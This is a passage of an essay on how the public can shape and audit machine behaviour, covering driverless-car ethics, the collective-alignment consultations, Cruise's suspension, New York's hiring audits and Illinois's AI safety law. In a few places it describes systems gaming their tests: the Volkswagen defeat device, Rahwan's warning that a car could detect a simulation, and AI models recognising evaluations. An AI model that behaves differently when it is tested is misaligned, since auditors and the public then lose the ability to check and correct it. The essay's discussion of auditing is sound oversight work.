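Awad and colleagues reply more convincingly that cars distribute risk even when nobody is about to die. Suppose a car leaves more room when it passes a cyclist, and so drives slightly closer to oncoming traffic. This might raise the risk of a passenger's death by 1 in 100 million and lower the cyclist's by 3 in 100 million. No one would notice the difference on a single trip, but over a billion such manoeuvres it would mean 10 more deaths among passengers and 30 fewer among cyclists. The public has a reason to care about that trade-off,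 but a survey would have to ask about it directly, because answers about certain death do not reveal how people feel about small risks.

### Majority taste and individual rights

In 2017 a German government commission published the first official ethical rules for driverless cars. According to Awad and colleagues, the rules put human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's players did, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But they prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' preference for sparing the young, one of their three strongest.

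If rights are supposed to protect people from the majority, their unpopularity is no reason to drop them. An elderly pedestrian has the same right to cross the road as a child, however many people would rather save the child. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that judging a car's decisions by how closely they match survey results treats opinions as moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) similarly criticizes Noothigattu and colleagues for calling their system's decisions "credible" without establishing that they are ethical.

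Noothigattu and colleagues respond that philosophers have not agreed on the right principles either, and that a car has to do something in the meantime. In their design, the car uses the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law has not settled it. A country with the German rule could set the weights for age and sex to zero and keep the weight for the number of people, so that the public would decide only among options that respect everyone's rights.

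Somebody must still choose the rights, and the public may not accept the choice. Awad and colleagues think governments can reasonably refuse to favour children. But they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, so they think governments should be ready to explain their decision.

### Lippmann's uninformed public

Lippmann's objection applies even to a perfectly representative survey. He wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". A click on a website, for example, takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of how cars work.

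Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless answers. This works for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that most people make in the same direction. If most people overestimate how well a car can recognize a child, averaging more answers will not correct the error.

Organizers can give people the facts before asking for their views. Citizens' assemblies do this by bringing together a random sample of the public to hear experts and discuss a question for several days. This costs far more per person than a website, so fewer people can take part. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes another option, a "hybrid" approach that combines laypeople's moral intuitions with expert judgement. For the car that passes a cyclist, engineers would estimate the two risks, and the public would decide how many passengers' deaths it would accept to prevent the 30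 deaths among cyclists. Lippmann would probably have approved of this division of work if the engineers also had to present their disagreements.

### Who has the last word

Even an informed and representative public has little power if a company can ignore its answers. Anthropic's researchers and their partners chose the 21 statements that started the discussion, the scoring method and the number of ideas to keep. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its internal reviewers decided which changes to make. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, which users cannot change.

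The companies have some good reasons to keep control. OpenAI points out that a person who ranks one political message cannot see what would happen if someone used the model to send a million of them. The company, not the participants, is also responsible for any harm its product may do. Both projects published their data, so outsiders can check whether the companies' conclusions follow from the answers.

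OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour. People have influence but not control if the company can overrule the consultation. To give them more control, a company could commit before the vote to adopting every proposal that reaches a set level of support, unless the proposal breaks the law or fails a published safety test. It could also commit to explaining each refusal. A regulator could make the result binding on all companies. That would also address the dilemma in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, where a carmaker would lose customers if only its cars sacrificed their passengers.

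## How a society checks and changes the machines it has accepted

Even a binding rule about how machines should behave has little effect if nobody checks whether they follow it. To close Rahwan's loop, somebody must observe how a machine behaves, compare that with what people agreed to, publish the result and, if necessary, force its owner to change or withdraw it.

### Judging machines by what they do

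Rahwan thinks an inspector would learn little about a modern learning program from its source code, because discrimination often comes from the interaction between the program and its data. A hiring program may contain no instruction about women but still rank them lower because it learned from a company's past decisions. He points out that we also judge people by their conduct rather than their neural circuitry, though he thinks a program's explanations of its decisions can help.

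He proposes professional "algorithm auditors". They could test a job-matching program with applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail, or run a car's software through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk onto cyclists. Outsiders can sometimes run such tests without the company's help. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

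A machine's behaviour can show that something is wrong without showing why. After the crash in Tempe, for example, investigators needed the car's data to find out why Uber's software had not braked in time. An auditor who finds a problem may therefore need the system's records and design documents to explain it.

A test is also useless if the machine behaves differently in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized the fixed routine of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

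Rahwan warns that a driverless car could detect that it is in a simulation, for example because the simulation contains far more ethical dilemmas than real traffic. He concludes that auditors have to keep monitoring a system in real use after it has passed its tests. Recent AI models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated.

This produces more data than people can read, so he expects other programs to do part of the work. One might continuously measure the bias of a news filter and raise an alarm when the bias passes a threshold. But some alarms will be due to chance. Suppose a monitor checks a hiring program every week and raises an alarm if the share of women who pass is less than four-fifths of the share of men. If 100 men and 100 women apply each week and everyone has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the monitor will raise about three false alarms a year. With 1,000 of each,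 it will almost never raise one. A small employer therefore has to collect data for longer before it can distinguish bias from chance.

### San Francisco's police robots

Sometimes the public changes the terms for using a machine before the machine has done anything. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let the police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. In the police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), chief William Scott called such use a last resort and thanked residents for their "overwhelming support".

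Protests followed, and a week later the supervisors voted unanimously to ban the lethal use of robots for the time being, as Fortune (2022) reported. Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The board also sent the question back to a committee, so it could still allow lethal robots in limited cases later.

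An officer would have operated the robot by remote control, so the original policy already had a human in the loop. The protesters disputed what the city should let that officer do, which is the kind of question Rahwan leaves to society. They showed that the chief had inferred too much from the first vote, although they were not a representative sample of the city.

The reversal was quick partly because a 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials' approval to use military equipment, so residents learned of the plan in time to object. The police also had not yet used a robot in this way, so the supervisors only had to change a document.

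### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already running driverless taxis in San Francisco when a regulator intervened. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Such a car can normally reach a safe state by pulling over, but the software had misread the collision.

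On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, including that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the local broadcaster KQED, the department said Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver, which put a person back on the loop.

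The DMV could suspend Cruise only 22 days after the crash because the company needed its permission to operate and the department did not have to win a lawsuit first. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the department before its cars could return. The department's weakness was that it relied on Cruise for much of its evidence about the crash, and a rule against misrepresentation deters a company only if officials are likely to discover the truth.

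The city had less power than the state and could only ask for different terms. The DMV shares authority over driverless cars with the California Public Utilities Commission. According to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the commission to require the cars to meet safety standards before it let companies expand. The commission approved an unlimited expansion, and after the suspension the city asked it again to reverse that decision.

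### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 tried to make checks routine for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

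The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of whether employers obeyed. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. They checked what the students found and asked the employers about anything they had missed. They counted 18 published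 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and some may have sent their notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

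The city's rules make that easy to claim. Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can avoid the audit by having a recruiter give the software's score and an interview equal weight. If the recruiter's impression of the interview mostly follows the score, the software has as much influence as before. In the SCHUFA case, the European court looked at how heavily banks relied on a score in practice, but New York largely leaves that judgement to the employer.

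The published results also look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below this level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. Such employers may be following sensible legal advice, because hiding an audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad result may help applicants win a discrimination case worth far more.

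Even an honest audit can hide a problem, because the rules let employers pool their data with others that use the same software. Suppose one employer's software passes 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, so women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men. If nine other employers each pass 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the pooled ratio is 0.87. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave open how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it.

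More audits appeared later, and Metaxa (2025) and her co-authors found 116 that employers or employment agencies had made public by early November 2024. But the number of employers using the software is unknown, so we can't tell whether most of them have published an audit or very few have.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's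 recommendations and will ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

### Audits of AI developers

Illinois has gone further with companies that develop the most powerful AI models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarizes SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California and New York State have similar laws but do not require an audit.

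How much any of these arrangements can achieve depends on what the inspector is allowed to see, who chooses the inspector, and what anyone can do if the inspector finds a problem.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-car permits | Crash information, much of it from the company | A state agency judges the company | The agency can suspend a permit immediately |
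| New York City's hiring audits | Data on past use of the software | The employer hires the auditor | Fines for not publishing, but none for a poor result |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Company documents, including unredacted versions | The developer hires the auditor | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

The strongest part of the Illinois law is the access it gives auditors. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need. But the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it hard for an auditor to prove a finding the developer disputes.

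The same text bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. *Null Compliance* cites pollution research that found false data from both companies and third-party auditors. In one of those studies, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could copy this arrangement fairly easily, because it already charges developers fees to administer the law.

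The power to compel is weaker. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and a $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The engrossed text provides for fines but does not let officials withdraw a dangerous model, whereas the DMV could withdraw Cruise's cars.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an auditor checks a company against standards that the company itself wrote. A developer with a vague framework may pass more easily than one that made precise commitments. The law sets the subjects that the framework must cover, but the public does not decide how much risk is acceptable. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants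 is outside its scope.

Other arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. An evaluator present during training might notice a problem months before an annual auditor does. But if the company can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator has a reason to avoid conflict, and nobody can force the company to act on a warning.

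Illinois offers a way to make such a promise binding. From 2028, a developer that has written the promise into its published framework will have to keep it or face a fine. The developer can still remove the promise, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Secrecy and speed

Publishing everything an auditor finds can be dangerous, because an explanation of how to get past a model's safeguards would help people misuse it, and details of a company's security would help thieves. Illinois therefore lets developers redact the audit report before they publish it. However, the attorney general also receives the redacted copy, so the official who enforces the law may not see the passage that proves a violation. The engrossed text requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but a regulator can't properly judge those reasons without reading the redacted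 text.

Tests also need some secrecy, because a company that knows the exact test cases can train its system to pass them. An auditor can publish the method and results but keep the test cases private and replace them regularly.

In New York, the risk of liability discourages employers from publishing their audits. The city could bar the use of published audits against employers in court. Employers would then probably publish more of them, but rejected applicants would lose evidence. Employers could instead file their audits with the city, which would at least let officials see the bad results. Employers that expect a lawsuit might still claim that the law doesn't apply to them, so officials would need the power to check that claim.

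Public decisions also take longer than software updates. New York City passed its hiring law in late 2021, began enforcing it in July 2023, and received the Comptroller's assessment in December 2025. A company that updates its program every month would have released about 48 versions in those four years. Annual audits can also lag behind updates. If an update in February introduces a bias and the auditor returns the following January, the program could reject people unfairly for 11 months before the audit.

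Illinois ties some of AI developers' duties to events. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new or substantially changed model, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. But a series of small updates may never count as a substantial change, even if together they alter the model's behaviour considerably.

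The DMV could act quickly against Cruise because the state had settled the grounds for a suspension before the crash. Other regulators could do the same, giving the public time to decide the limits in advance so that officials can enforce them quickly. Quick action will sometimes be mistaken. If a fleet of driverless cars prevents one injury a week compared with human drivers, an unjustified three-week suspension leads to three more injuries. If a recent update caused the fault, the regulator could order the company to restore the previous version during the investigation, which would keep the service running. Restoring it may take only hours.
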